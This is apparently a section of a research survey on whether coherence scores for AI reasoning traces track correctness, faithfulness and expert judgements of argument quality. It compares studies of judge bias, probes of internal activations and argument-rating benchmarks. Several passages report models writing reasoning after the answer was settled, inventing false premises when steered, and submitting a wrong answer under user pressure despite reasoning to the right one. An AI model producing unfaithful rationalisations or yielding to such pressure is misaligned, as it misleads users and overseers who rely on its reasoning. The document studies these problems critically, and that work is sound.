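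### Why a correlation across models doesn't sort traces

Kim and Yang's TRACE score correlated strongly with accuracy across model-benchmark pairs, but differences in difficulty could explain much of that correlation. Someone choosing among several traces for one question needs to know whether traces with right answers score higher than those with wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and a judge gives all ten traces for a given question the same coherence grade.

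| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers | Coherence of every trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Hard | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Across all 20 traces, those with right answers average about 7.5 for coherence and those with wrong answers 5.3. The AUROC is 85%, counting ties as half. Within either question, the AUROC is 50%, or chance, because the coherence grade reflects only how hard the question was. Comparisons across models have the same weakness if the more accurate models also write more tidily. A useful test therefore samples many traces per question and compares those with right and wrong answers to the same question.

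A score may also depend on the answer instead of the reasoning. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) sampled ten traces per question, then either replaced every final answer with the correct one or deleted the lines that gave the final answer. They left the rest of each trace unchanged, so a score based on the reasoning should barely have changed. One of the methods they tested, RACE, combines coherence within a trace with agreement between traces and other signals. On graduate-level science questions answered by Gemma-3-27B, its AUROC was 24% with the answers replaced and 59% with them removed.

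The paper's own method, TRACT, scored 74% in both conditions. It uses features such as hedging words, question marks and step length, and does not check the logic. But TRACT produces one number from all ten traces, so it can indicate that a model is likely to get a question wrong, but not which trace to trust.

With strong models, coherence may vary too little to distinguish one solution from another. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators graded the coherence of 18 solutions, and 92% of their judgements were the same grade. Yeadon and colleagues dropped the measure. In the main set, 35% of the answers were wrong.

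### Mathematical traces before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for its final answer, not for its steps. To see whether the steps improve anyway, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on grade-school problems. GPT-4o translated each solution into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, and looked for four types of error:

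- *False premise*: the solution misreads the question or adds to it, for instance by treating a monthly salary as annual.
- *False rule*: the solution uses the wrong operation or an invalid inference. For instance, it adds 80 basketball fans to 60 chess fans to get 140, although 40 students like both.
- *Calculator error*: the arithmetic is wrong, as in "one-third of 9 = 4".
- *Format error*: the final answer is not in the required box.

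A solution counted as coherent if it had no errors, which is closer to correctness than most definitions of coherence. Version E of the clinic trace would fail because it has a false premise. Version B would probably fail too, since the prompt's examples include a solution marked as having an error for leaving out a division.

On problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, coherence rose from 0% to about 85%. However, Samineni and colleagues checked coherence only for right answers, so the score before training had to be 0%, however good the reasoning steps were. Problems that the model got right both times allow a fairer comparison, and coherence improved on those too, reaching as much as 96% after training. When the model had several attempts at a problem, the problem counted as coherent if at least one attempt was both correct and error-free.

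The paper concludes that training can improve local coherence without producing correct solutions. That may be true, but its measure can't show it, because no solution with a wrong answer could count as coherent. In the paper's results, coherence and correctness improved together. The paper describes cases where training turned a right answer into a wrong one as rare.

The judge was also weak. GPT-4o correctly labeled 57.8% of a test set in which half the solutions had no errors, so a judge that never found an error would have scored 50%. A better experiment would use a stronger judge and also grade the steps of wrong answers.

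### How a long reasoning chain sways a judge

Tu and colleagues asked judges whether they were certain an answer was correct, first showing only the question and answer, then adding the reasoning. The table gives the share of answers each judge accepted for 500 factual questions. Qwen3-8B had answered 23.2% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 46.4%.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers: alone | Qwen3-8B's answers: with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers: alone | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers: with reasoning |
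|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 46.6% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 93.2% | 61.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 52.8% | 91.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 46.0% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 48.8% | 69.8% |

The two weak judges accepted more answers whenever they saw reasoning. The three stronger judges became stricter when they saw Qwen3-8B's reasoning, and two of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also became more accurate. But DeepSeek-V3.1's more polished reasoning misled all three. When they saw it, GPT-4o accepted 87% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, up from 17%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 63%, up from 12%.

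These judges date from 2025 or earlier and had to give a verdict without reasoning first, so the judges of late 2026 may be less susceptible. The direction of the effect is still a warning for anyone who uses a coherence score as a stand-in for correctness, because coherence scores are higher for well-organised reasoning.

Tu and colleagues also damaged the flow of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on a set of factual questions by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as one giving the length of the Earth's orbit. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were right. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start of the trace, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end.

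Conversely, the answer a judge is given affects its verdict on the steps. In the physics study, the researchers gave seven judges an answer described as known to be correct and had them look for false steps. When that answer was really the solution's own wrong answer, the rate at which judges flagged flawed solutions was 66 percentage points lower on average than when they had the true answer. When the researchers supplied a false answer alongside an error-free solution, the rate rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags were on a step in the middle of the reasoning.

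Strong judges were also misled by wrong reference answers. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when given no answer and 19% when told that the wrong answer was correct. Judges can be given wrong answers without deliberate deception, because benchmarks contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 benchmark answers they reviewed to be wrong or physically defective.

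Giving judges the correct answer barely helped them find errors in solutions that reached it. On these solutions, their average balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the answer and 0.597 with it, where 0.5 is chance. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of clean ones passed.

### Whether the trace reflects the computation

Faithfulness concerns how the model reached its answer, which coherence metrics don't measure because they assess only what it wrote. Researchers study faithfulness by examining the model's internal computation or by intervening while it runs.

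In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through a reasoning trace. For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same partial trace and report whether it indicated an answer yet. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before it appeared in the text. Much of the deliberation in those traces came after the answer was, in effect, settled.

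On GPQA Diamond, which has harder science questions, the probes and the reader improved at nearly the same rate. The average gap between their rates of improvement was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on MMLU-Redux. For gpt-oss-120b, the two benchmarks differed less, with gaps of 0.227 on GPQA Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU-Redux.

Reasoning that includes backtracking may reflect the model's computation more faithfully than tidier reasoning. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in traces where the probes showed a large shift in the predicted answer. Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results on whether the shift came at the same moment as the backtracking, so the link is clear for whole traces but not for single steps. A rubric that penalises changes of mind could still score traces highest when they were written after the model had settled on its answer. Training on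 reasoning with the backtracking edited out, as *MiraMind* did, could raise coherence while removing a sign of real uncertainty.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict whether a model would call an external tool before it wrote any reasoning. They then steered the model by altering the activations that carried this decision, which flipped its behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The trace often contained arguments for the new decision rather than against it.

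*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports steering models towards wrong answers. Some of the resulting traces invented false premises to support the answer, while others kept true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. A coherence judge could catch the invalid conclusions, but it would miss the false premises unless it checked whether they were true.

Some decisions come late in the reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, probes had an AUROC of 64% to 68% through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, little better than a text-only baseline. Their AUROC rose to 98% at the end. *Why2Speak* also warns that a probe applied after the reasoning may only be detecting what the model has just written.

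Internal measurements can also mislead. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a mathematics problem on which the measured probability of the answer stayed at 0 through the step that contained the inference, then jumped to 1 when Qwen2.5-14B stated the answer. The method may detect when the model is ready to write a particular token but miss that it has already solved the problem.

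### When the trace and the answer come apart

Sometimes a model's reasoning trace reaches one answer and the model submits another. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models questions and then challenged their answers over eight rounds without offering new evidence. One question was where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After the challenge "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B's trace went back over the options and ended with the correct one, C, but the model submitted D.

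In about half of the cases where Qwen3-32B first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the trace still concluded in favour of the right answer. The share was much lower with the model's separate thinking mode turned off.

| Questions | Thinking | First switches to a wrong answer | Trace still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | on | 67 | 50.7% |
| General knowledge | off | 179 | 12.8% |
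| MMLU-Pro | on | 40 | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | off | 82 | 14.6% |

On the general-knowledge questions, thinking raised the number of switches with a correct trace from about 23 to 34, but it cut all other switches from about 156 to 33. Most of the rise in the share of switches with a correct trace therefore comes from errors that thinking prevented. This suggests a less alarming explanation than Li and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning causes the gap between trace and answer.

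The mismatches seem real. When GPT-4o read 100 of these traces, it extracted the same conclusion from 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and found a different conclusion in one. Regenerating the answer to match the trace lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on the general-knowledge questions and 1.7 on MMLU-Pro. The traces also mentioned the option the user was pushing, and the new answer was often that option.

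### Why the text alone cannot settle faithfulness

Two models could both write version A of the clinic trace, word for word. One might compute 42 and then 8 as it writes. The other might have been trained on the same problem, produce the answer 8 internally before writing the first line, and then generate the steps that usually accompany it. Any score computed from the text would be the same for both, but only the first trace would be faithful.

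The text can still give a judge reason to suspect that the reasoning was written to justify an answer already chosen. The rubric in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) has a label, "post-hoc rationalization", for reasoning that seems reverse-engineered and doesn't support the conclusion. A judge can use it to find clumsy rationalisations, but a good rationalisation does support its conclusion, so the label wouldn't apply. Stating the answer first doesn't prove rationalisation either, because the writer may have worked it out honestly.

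A more direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. A researcher could change 42 to 40 in the clinic trace and let the model continue. An answer of 10 would suggest that the model uses that line. An answer of 8 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the line or noticed the mistake and recalculated. One edit proves little, but if such edits hardly ever change a model's answers, its traces are weak evidence of how it works.

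### The case for valid traces as evidence of ability

Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces can be unfaithful but deny that this makes them worthless. They define reasoning as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on the results of earlier steps. A language model can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces its next token. If a problem needs more, the model has to record intermediate results and build on them, and writing them out is one way to do so. Nwadike and colleagues draw on a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealised transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can simulate any computation of *t* steps if it can write *t* intermediate tokens.

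On such a problem, a valid trace from the question to the answer is good evidence that the model can solve problems of that kind, even if the trace doesn't record everything the model did to reach the answer. Similarly, a published proof leaves out the mathematician's false starts, but readers still accept it as evidence that the mathematician can prove the theorem.

The GPQA results for DeepSeek-R1 fit this argument, since the predicted answer improved as the written reasoning progressed. But the theoretical result shows only that writing adds computing power, not that each sentence describes the computation the model did while writing it. Which problems require writing also depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, the probes predicted the full-size DeepSeek-R1's answers accurately almost from the start. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, they began near chance and improved sharply only in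 the second half of the trace.

A valid trace is also weaker evidence if the model has seen the problem, or thousands like it, in training. Nwadike and colleagues compare solving the fourth problem of a type with solving the 10,001st, which may take little more than completing a familiar pattern. The argument also requires the trace to be valid, not just coherent. They recommend checking steps mechanically where possible, for instance by recomputing the arithmetic, and treating a judge's rubric grade as weaker evidence.

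How much faithfulness matters depends on the reader's purpose. A manager arranging cover for the clinic can rely on version A however the model arrived at it, because 50 − 3 × 14 is 8. An auditor who wants to know whether the model calculated the number or copied it from last week's rota can't find out by checking the arithmetic.

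## Agreement between model scores and human judgements of argument quality

Some questions have no answer key, such as whether approval voting is a good system or how a court should decide a case on which its judges disagree. The best available standard for these questions is the judgement of people who know the subject, so a coherence score that tracked their judgement would be useful.

### What makes an argument good

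In 2017 Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues surveyed the literature on argumentation and sorted its criteria for argument quality into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions. The three main ones are *cogency*, which concerns logic; *effectiveness*, which concerns persuasion; and *reasonableness*, which concerns an argument's contribution to settling a disagreement. Another 11 are subdimensions of these three, and the last is overall quality.

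A short argument based on the clinic trace might be, "Fifty patients have bookings and our nurses can see only 42, so we should hire an agency nurse for the day." The table lists a question about this argument for each part of the taxonomy.

| Dimension | Part | Question about the clinic argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | Are the figures of 50 and 42 believable? |
| Cogency | Local relevance | Do they bear on whether to hire a nurse? |
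| Cogency | Local sufficiency | Are they enough to justify hiring one? |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Does the writer come across as trustworthy? |
| Effectiveness | Emotional appeal | Does the argument make the manager receptive? |
| Effectiveness | Clarity | Is the wording correct, unambiguous and to the point? |
| Effectiveness | Appropriateness | Does the tone suit the issue? |
| Effectiveness | Arrangement | Do the points come in the right order? |
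| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | Would the staff accept this as a fair way to argue? |
| Reasonableness | Global relevance | Does it help them reach a decision? |
| Reasonableness | Global sufficiency | Does it answer obvious objections, such as moving eight appointments to tomorrow? |

The local parts of argument quality concern the link between premises and conclusion, and the global parts concern the argument's place in a discussion. The clinic argument may well be locally sufficient, but it isn't globally sufficient because it ignores the option of moving appointments.

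### Where the coherence components fit

The next table maps flow, contradiction and completeness onto the taxonomy. The mapping is an analysis of the definitions, not an experimental result.

| Coherence component | Nearest part of the taxonomy | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Flow as smooth wording | Clarity | Effectiveness |
| Flow as sensible order | Arrangement | Effectiveness |
| Flow as prerequisites stated before use | Arrangement, with some clarity | Effectiveness |
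| Flow as entailment | Local sufficiency, in a strict form | Cogency |
| Freedom from contradiction | No single part; conflicting premises can't all be acceptable | Cogency |
| Completeness | Local sufficiency | Cogency |
| None | Local acceptability | Cogency |

Most flow metrics therefore measure something the taxonomy counts as persuasiveness. Flow still matters, because a reader has to follow an argument before judging it. But if a composite index gives flow a third of the weight, a model can raise its score by becoming more persuasive without giving better reasons.

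A more serious gap is that none of the three components measures local acceptability. For example, none of them covers the unacceptable premise about a fourth nurse in version E of the clinic trace. Even when another line conflicts with such a premise, a contradiction check doesn't show which of the two is false.

Completeness is also a narrower idea than sufficiency. A judge can check whether a calculation includes every required step, but sufficiency in an ordinary argument is a matter of degree. Twenty examples may support a general claim better than two, though neither set entails it. Global sufficiency also requires answering objections, which completeness usually does not include.

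### How far people agree

Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts grade 320 short arguments from online debates on a three-point scale for each of the 15 dimensions. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues had students grade the same arguments with simpler definitions. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was low in both groups.

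| Dimension | Agreement among experts | Agreement among students |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Cogency | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Local acceptability | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Arrangement | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Clarity | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Global sufficiency | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| All dimensions together | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Even these figures overstate how well human judges agree. Wachsmuth and colleagues chose their three experts from a group of seven because they agreed well in a pilot. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept only the three sets of grades that agreed best when more than three students had graded an argument. Agreement between the experts and the students was only 0.25.

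The experts agreed more on overall quality than on arrangement, clarity or local sufficiency, the aspects closest to flow and completeness. Sub-scores are therefore harder to validate than a total score, because the human grades for each component are noisier.

Noise in human grades limits how closely any judge's scores can correlate with them. Suppose each person's grade is a shared view plus an independent error, and two people's grades correlate at r. A judge whose scores matched the shared view exactly would correlate with one person's grades at √r, which is 0.63 when r = 0.40. Averaging three people's grades raises this limit to √(3r / (1 + 2r)), or 0.82. A correlation of 0.6 could therefore be close to the limit for one person's grades but well below it for an average of three. A judge can also agree with people more than they agree with one another without having better judgement,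 since its grades may just be less noisy.

Two law graduates agreed even less in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), by Suttle and Lillis. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of 15 appeal cases on which the judges had split. The graduates compared 180 pairs of these arguments and chose the one in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They made the same choice in 100 pairs (56%), compared with 50% expected from random choices, and kappa was 0.116.

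The task was unusually hard because capable models had written both arguments in each pair, and both supported the same side of the same case. If one argument in every pair was better, and the two graduates were equally good at identifying it and made independent errors, 56% agreement would mean that each chose the better argument two-thirds of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with each graduate on only two-thirds of the pairs.

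Some disagreements between raters persist even when they grade carefully. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) gives the example of a critique of the argument that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs to a person whose government removed them at birth, and objects that it would be odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree. Four raters gave the critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 out of 1, and discussion didn't resolve their disagreement because they had different intuitions about the case.

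Discussion resolved most of the raters' other disagreements. Four to six raters separately graded a test set of up to 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings comparing their reasons. They were told to change a grade only for reasons related to the argument, not because others disagreed. Most of the large gaps arose because raters read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. After discussion, nearly all of those gaps shrank to 0.3 or less, and only three large ones remained. Some raters came to agree on how strong a critique was even though they disagreed about its conclusion.

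### GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on debate arguments

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 grade the same debate arguments. Both models are obsolete, but two problems with the comparison recur in newer work.

When PaLM 2 graded the arguments three times, alpha between the runs was 0.98 or 0.99, but it fell to between 0.76 and 0.78 when the model had to explain its grades. GPT-3.5's alpha was between 0.73 and 0.78. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues conclude that models grade more consistently than people. But three runs of one model resemble one person grading three times, whereas the human figures compare three different people. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that repeated runs can stand in for separate annotators.

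The same problem affects their finding that PaLM 2's grades can improve agreement among annotators. Adding one PaLM 2 grade to the three experts' grades lowered alpha from 0.40 to 0.37, while adding five raised it to 0.50. But with five PaLM 2 grades, 10 of the 28 pairs of grades compare the model with itself. Consistency among the model's own grades can therefore raise alpha, just as adding five copies of one expert's grades would.

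The choice of arguments also limits the comparison. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared the models with people only on arguments that all three members of a human group had graded alike. The experts were unanimous on cogency for 122 arguments and on appropriateness for just 53. On these subsets, PaLM 2's agreement with people reached 0.71 for appropriateness and global relevance. This is a fair test of whether the model can recognise clear cases, but it excludes the arguments that people graded differently, where a second opinion would be useful.

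Sufficiency was the weak point even on the clear cases, where GPT-3.5's grades for local and global sufficiency agreed with the experts' less than would be expected by chance. Since completeness falls under sufficiency, completeness scores from models of that generation deserve little trust when the text is an ordinary argument.

### Twelve open models on pairs of arguments

Comparing two arguments is easier than grading one on a fixed scale, because it doesn't require deciding what each score means. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, with 7 to 104 billion parameters, on 1,271 debate arguments and 13,952 pairs. For each pair, the model chose the stronger argument or called a tie, first on logic, then on rhetoric, then on dialectic (the taxonomy's reasonableness). None of the models tested is close to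 the best models of late 2026.

Ocampo and colleagues turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument i a strength γᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument twice as strong as another should win two out of three comparisons between them. Fitting the model to all the choices gives every argument a score, including arguments that were never compared with each other.

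Llama-3.3-70B did best when its prompt included three example comparisons. Averaged over logic, rhetoric and dialectic, its results were as follows.

| Measure | Llama-3.3-70B | Always choosing the first argument | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice as the human | 52.9% | about 47% | 35.8% |
| Published kappa | 0.493 | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.286 |
| Pearson correlation of rankings | 0.473 | 0.103 | −0.021 |
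| Spearman correlation of rankings | 0.477 | 0.121 | −0.014 |
| Kendall correlation of rankings | 0.327 | 0.081 | −0.009 |

The published kappa of 0.493 can't be the ordinary statistic, so it can't be read as moderate agreement. Ordinary kappa corrects for chance, so random choices and a fixed choice should both score about 0. Applying the usual formula to the published shares of each choice gives Llama-3.3-70B a kappa of roughly 0.19 for logic. Without examples in its prompt, Mistral-22B had a published kappa of 0.381, even though it chose the second argument in about 90% of pairs and its ranking had a slightly negative correlation with the human one.

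The correlations are better evidence because they show that Llama-3.3-70B's ranking contains information about human preferences that a fixed choice doesn't. Each argument appears in about 22 pairs, so many errors on single pairs cancel out in the ranking.

The model's shortfall is harder to measure because only one crowdworker judged each pair. We therefore can't calculate how well people agree with each other, so a correlation of 0.47 could be far from the limit or fairly near it. Ties also limited the model's agreement with the crowdworkers. They called 14.4% of pairs a tie on logic, while Llama-3.3-70B called 3.8% a tie, so their judgements had to differ on at least 10.6% of pairs.

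The model did about equally well on logic, rhetoric and dialectic, with Pearson correlations of 0.474, 0.476 and 0.469. Ocampo and colleagues infer that none of the three was harder to judge. But the correlations would also be similar if the model and the crowdworkers both relied largely on a general impression, which is the halo effect again. The prompt didn't tell the model to ignore the other two dimensions when judging one, and Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive wording may have influenced its choices about logic.

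Stability again did not indicate quality. For each pair, Mistral-7B gave the same answer in all three runs, but when its prompt contained no examples, four-fifths of its answers about logic were "Tie".

### Critiques of philosophical arguments

The dataset from Cooper and colleagues is a more demanding test. Its subjects include ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety, where few questions have an accepted answer. Each item pairs a position text with a critique, and the experts rate the critique, not the position. Cooper and colleagues reason that people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree on whether an objection to it is any good.

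The raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales.

| Scale | Meaning of a 1 |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything the critique asserts is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can pin down what it argues |
| Dead weight | None of the text contributes to the criticism |
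| Single issue | The critique keeps to one objection |
| Overall | It refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

Centrality times strength measures how much a critique damages the position. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and a reader who fully believed the position should become a quarter less confident in it. Raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding to get the overall score. Good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation might get only 0.5 if the text around it is confused and mistaken.

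Flow plays a small part in this rubric. The clarity scale doesn't measure ease of reading, and a dense but rigorous proof would normally get a 1. Correctness covers whether a critique's assertions are acceptable, which the coherence components leave out.

#### Two critiques that differ in one claim

One position text contains an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

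One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is wrong because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05. Another critique correctly places the hidden "ought" in the second premise, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, people ought to do what she thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave this one 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

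Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. It accepted that the first premise "smuggles in" a moral claim and praised the critique for its precision.

Both critiques are clear, stick to one issue and don't contradict themselves. The good one explains its point more fully, so it might get a slightly higher completeness score. But the bad critique would still be bad with more explanation, because its central claim is false. A coherence judge would have to assess that claim to tell the two apart properly, and many coherence prompts include an instruction not to do this.

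#### Sub-scores that disagree while their product agrees

Four experts rated a critique of approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Their strength scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 and their centrality scores from 0.33 to 0.50. The products of these two scores ranged only from 0.21 to 0.34, and the overall scores from 0.27 to 0.35.

The raters agreed on how much damage the critique did, but not on whether it made a strong case for a minor point or a weaker case for a bigger one. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they use only the product of strength and importance when they score models. Coherence rubrics have a similar ambiguity when graders deduct points for the gap in version B under different sub-scores but give the same total. Low agreement on sub-scores therefore doesn't always mean that graders see different faults.

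#### How the models did

Cooper and colleagues score a model mainly on whether it ranks critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert. If the model reverses two critiques, the penalty is the difference between the expert's scores for them. The penalty is 0.02 for reversing critiques that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43, and 0.90 for reversing critiques scored 0.95 and 0.05. If the model ties two critiques, the penalty is half the difference.

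| Judge | Average cost | As a share of the worst possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| Random scores | 0.173 | 50% |

The last column assumes that random scores lose half as much as a judge that gets every pair wrong. GPT-4o, the judge used for many older coherence scores, did only slightly better than random. These results give no reason to trust it to judge the quality of a philosophical argument, though it could still be good at spotting a missing multiplication.

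Extra reasoning before the rating made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's cost from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, both changes within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to questions without checkable answers.

To compare models with people, they use a second measure that covers all the scales. If Δ is the difference between the two raters' scores, the cost is

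0.5·|Δ overall| + 0.2·|Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1·|Δ correctness| + 0.1·|Δ clarity| + 0.05·|Δ dead weight| + 0.05·|Δ single issue|.

If an expert gives a critique a clarity score below 0.5, only the clarity and overall scores count, because the other ratings mean little when nobody can understand the critique. The other experts' ratings were closer than GPT-5's to the first ratings by Cooper, the main rater.

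| Other expert | Critiques in common | Expert's average cost | GPT-5's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

GPT-5 was therefore behind the experts in September 2025, though not far behind, and several generations of models have followed it.

Two weaknesses in the dataset could inflate a model's score. Model-written critiques are mostly weak, and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong, so a judge could score well by recognising who wrote a text. Cooper gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so a high score largely means agreement with one person. The experts also share a rubric and have discussed many cases together, so philosophers from outside the group might agree with them less.

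#### The larger version

The dataset has since grown and been named LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the larger version on its benchmark page.

| | September 2025 | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Position texts | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Main score | Cost of wrongly ordered pairs | Pearson correlation × 100 |

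*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines LMCA with two other benchmarks into a single index. The index is meant to measure whether models can help with questions that experiments won't settle soon, including how to handle the risks of AI.

The new score measures how closely a model's overall ratings correlate with the average of the experts' ratings. LMCA's developers estimate that the best achievable score is about 85, because the experts don't fully agree. A model that scored 80 would therefore be close to the limit, even though the scale runs to 100.

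The old measure compares critiques of the same position, while the correlation is calculated across the whole collection. A judge that rated each critique only by whether the position it addresses tends to attract weak critiques could therefore gain on the correlation but not on the old measure.

### Model judges and lawyers

In the study by Suttle and Lillis, the model judges read competing submissions and decided the case, rather than grading the arguments. The researchers recorded which of the four advocate models won most often. Comparing those results with the law graduates' choices shows indirectly whether the judges and the graduates found the same arguments persuasive.

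Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first. It won 66% of its comparisons judged by one and 59% of those judged by the other, and the model judges also found it the most persuasive. The judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive of the four models, but neither graduate ranked it last. One graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro clearly last, and the other saw little difference between Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

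Suttle and Lillis infer that the judges respond to features that the graduates don't consider important. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it comes from four advocates and two graduates who hardly agree with each other. The number of arguments may be one such feature. The four Qwen judges chose the advocate who made more arguments 55% to 59% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only 43% to 45% of the time.

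Swapping the order of the two submissions also changed the judges' decisions in 11% to 58% of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decisions least often, and GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, most often. The order doesn't affect the quality of either argument, so a decision that changes with it is poor evidence of which argument was better.

Suttle and Lillis also checked a model's labels for legal writing against human ones. Two research assistants marked the type of the first, last and main argument in 50 submissions, choosing from text, purpose, precedent and the legal system as a whole. Kappa between them was 0.42 to 0.49, and Suttle chose between their labels where they differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final labels for 70% of first arguments, 60% of last ones and 50% of main ones. Identifying the main argument takes more judgement than finding the first, and it is closer to what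 rating quality requires. A later review of some mismatches found that both labels were usually reasonable.

### Why different measures of agreement give different answers

The same legal submissions show that people and models can agree fairly well on which submission has more arguments while hardly ever agreeing on the exact number. The research assistants also counted the separate arguments in each submission, and they gave the same number in only one case out of 50, because one split the text more finely than the other. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5's counts had a correlation of 0.55 with the counts that Suttle settled on.

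Exact agreement also depends on scoring habits that have little to do with understanding. The average critique in the conceptual dataset scores a little over 0.3. Cooper and colleagues found that giving every critique that average produced a smaller squared error than all but a few of the leading models did, even though a constant score uses no information about individual critiques and can't rank them.

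Hard cases need separate attention because easy ones can dominate an average. Suppose a judge gets 95% of 80 easy pairs right and guesses on 20 hard ones. It will be right on 86 of the 100 pairs, and nothing in that figure reveals the guessing. The studies treat hard cases in quite different ways:

- Mirzakhmedova and colleagues removed arguments on which people disagreed, so their results describe clear cases.
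- Ocampo and colleagues kept every pair but had one human choice for each, so an error by the model looks the same as an error by the crowdworker.
- Cooper and colleagues added critiques on which their best model judges disagreed, which makes the collection harder. Their ranking cost then gives little weight to pairs that the expert scored almost alike.

Low agreement on hard cases is also difficult to interpret, because human judgements are least reliable there. In the most informative design, several people grade each hard case, discuss it and grade it again. Cooper and colleagues used this design for their test set. The experts' first ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 on the measure that covers all the scales, and GPT-5's differed by 0.169. The comparison favours the experts somewhat, because their revised ratings went into the average, but it gives a better idea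 of the remaining gap than agreement with one person's first rating.

### What ratings of arguments can show about coherence scores

These studies test whether a model can judge argument quality when asked, but they don't test coherence scores. The evidence on coherence scores comes from studies in which people and the model judge graded the same property, as in the validation of the *Filtered Reasoning Score*.

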